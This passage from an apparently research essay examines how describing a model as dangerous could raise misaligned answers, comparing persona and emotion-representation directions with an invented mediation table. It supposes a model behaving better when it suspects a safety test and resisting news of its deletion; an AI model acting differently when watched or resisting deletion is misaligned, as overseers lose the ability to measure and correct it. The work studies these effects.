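Activation along a direction that responds to the topic of danger would rise for both the threat about the model and the threat about Orion. If both threats raised it equally but only the threat about the model changed behavior, that change would probably not have come through this direction. The difference between the two increases is therefore a better measurement than either increase alone.

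The model might also treat the description as a role to play. If the persona direction carried that effect, the mediation result would be correct, but it would be evidence about role-play rather than about what the model takes itself to be. One check is to put the description where an instruction would be out of place, such as in a news article the user wants summarized, and then ask unrelated questions. Another is to ask the model to answer as usual, which should stop the role-play without changing the description's factual claim.

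Training the description into the model would remove the cue from the prompt, but the experimenter would then have to find the direction again, as Sturgeon and colleagues did with the truth direction.

A text about danger and monitoring may also make a model suspect that it is in a safety test and behave better. Suppose a threat added 6 percentage points of misbehavior through a persona direction and removed 6 because the model suspected a test. The total effect would be zero, so an experimenter who looked only at behavior would conclude that the threat had no effect. The mediated share would be undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Reporting each effect in percentage points avoids the division, and the text about safeguards gives some idea of how much suspicion of being watched contributes.

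Blocking a direction can also reduce misbehavior by damaging the model. The usual steering controls help check for this, including a comparison direction that carries as much of the model's activity as the persona direction does. General benchmarks help too, but a model could pass them all and still have lost the ability to write a villain for a novelist. Lu and colleagues' capping seems to have been fairly selective. Capped Qwen still accepted the role of the inside-information broker, but pointed the user toward legal alternatives or refused the harmful requests.

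### Emotion-like states as another route

A threatening description might change a model's behavior without changing its character. People who hear that others consider them dangerous may act badly out of fear or anger while their character stays the same, and a model could have learned this pattern from human writing. Anthropic published *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* in April 2026. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of that work, Anthropic found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including frustration and desperation. These representations track the emotional tone of a conversation and influence what the model writes.

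Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude feels anything. The critique argues that the representations also lack many of the functions that emotions have in animals, such as reorganizing attention and changing the speed of decisions. That dispute matters little here, because a threat could affect the model through a representation of desperation whether or not that representation counts as an emotion.

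If the persona route is right, a calm description of the model as dangerous should cause misbehavior. If the emotion route is right, upsetting news unrelated to the model's character should also cause it. News of a failed project or a user's bereavement would be a better choice than news that someone plans to delete the model, which would give it a practical reason to resist.

*Social Priors* tested both routes for its own effect. It trained control models on stories of misfortune in which nobody was at fault, and these models did not become suspicious of users. Only 4% of their descriptions of a user mentioned manipulation or something like it, compared with 36% for the model trained on documents about exploitative users. An earlier control failed because its accounts of accidents and crimes were too dispassionate to make the model's replies gloomier. A control for emotion therefore needs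 emotional prose as well as a sad subject.

The experimenters also steered the models along a mixture of negative-emotion directions. Steering by up to four times the difference between the most and least trusting models changed the amount of money sent by at most 13 cents, though stronger steering had more effect. Emotion directions therefore explain little of how those models treated other people. A threat aimed at the model itself may be more likely to activate these directions.

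The experimenter can compare the two routes in one experiment by holding both directions and then releasing them one at a time. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes this way of dividing an effect among several mediators. Each mediator's share is the change it causes while the others stay at their original levels, and a remainder covers the effects they have only in combination. The table extends the invented example, and the prompt always includes the threat.

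| Persona direction | Emotion direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | 3% |
| Released | Held | 5% |
| Held | Released | 4% |
| Released | Released | 10% |

Without the threat, the rate was 2%, so 1 of the 8 added points bypasses both directions. The persona direction accounts for 2 points by itself and the emotion direction for 1, which leaves 4 that appear only when both are free to move. The earlier calculation counted all 4 as the persona direction's effect because it never held the emotion direction fixed. The overlap could well be large in practice, since emotionally distressed users were among those who moved Lu and colleagues' models farthest from the Assistant.
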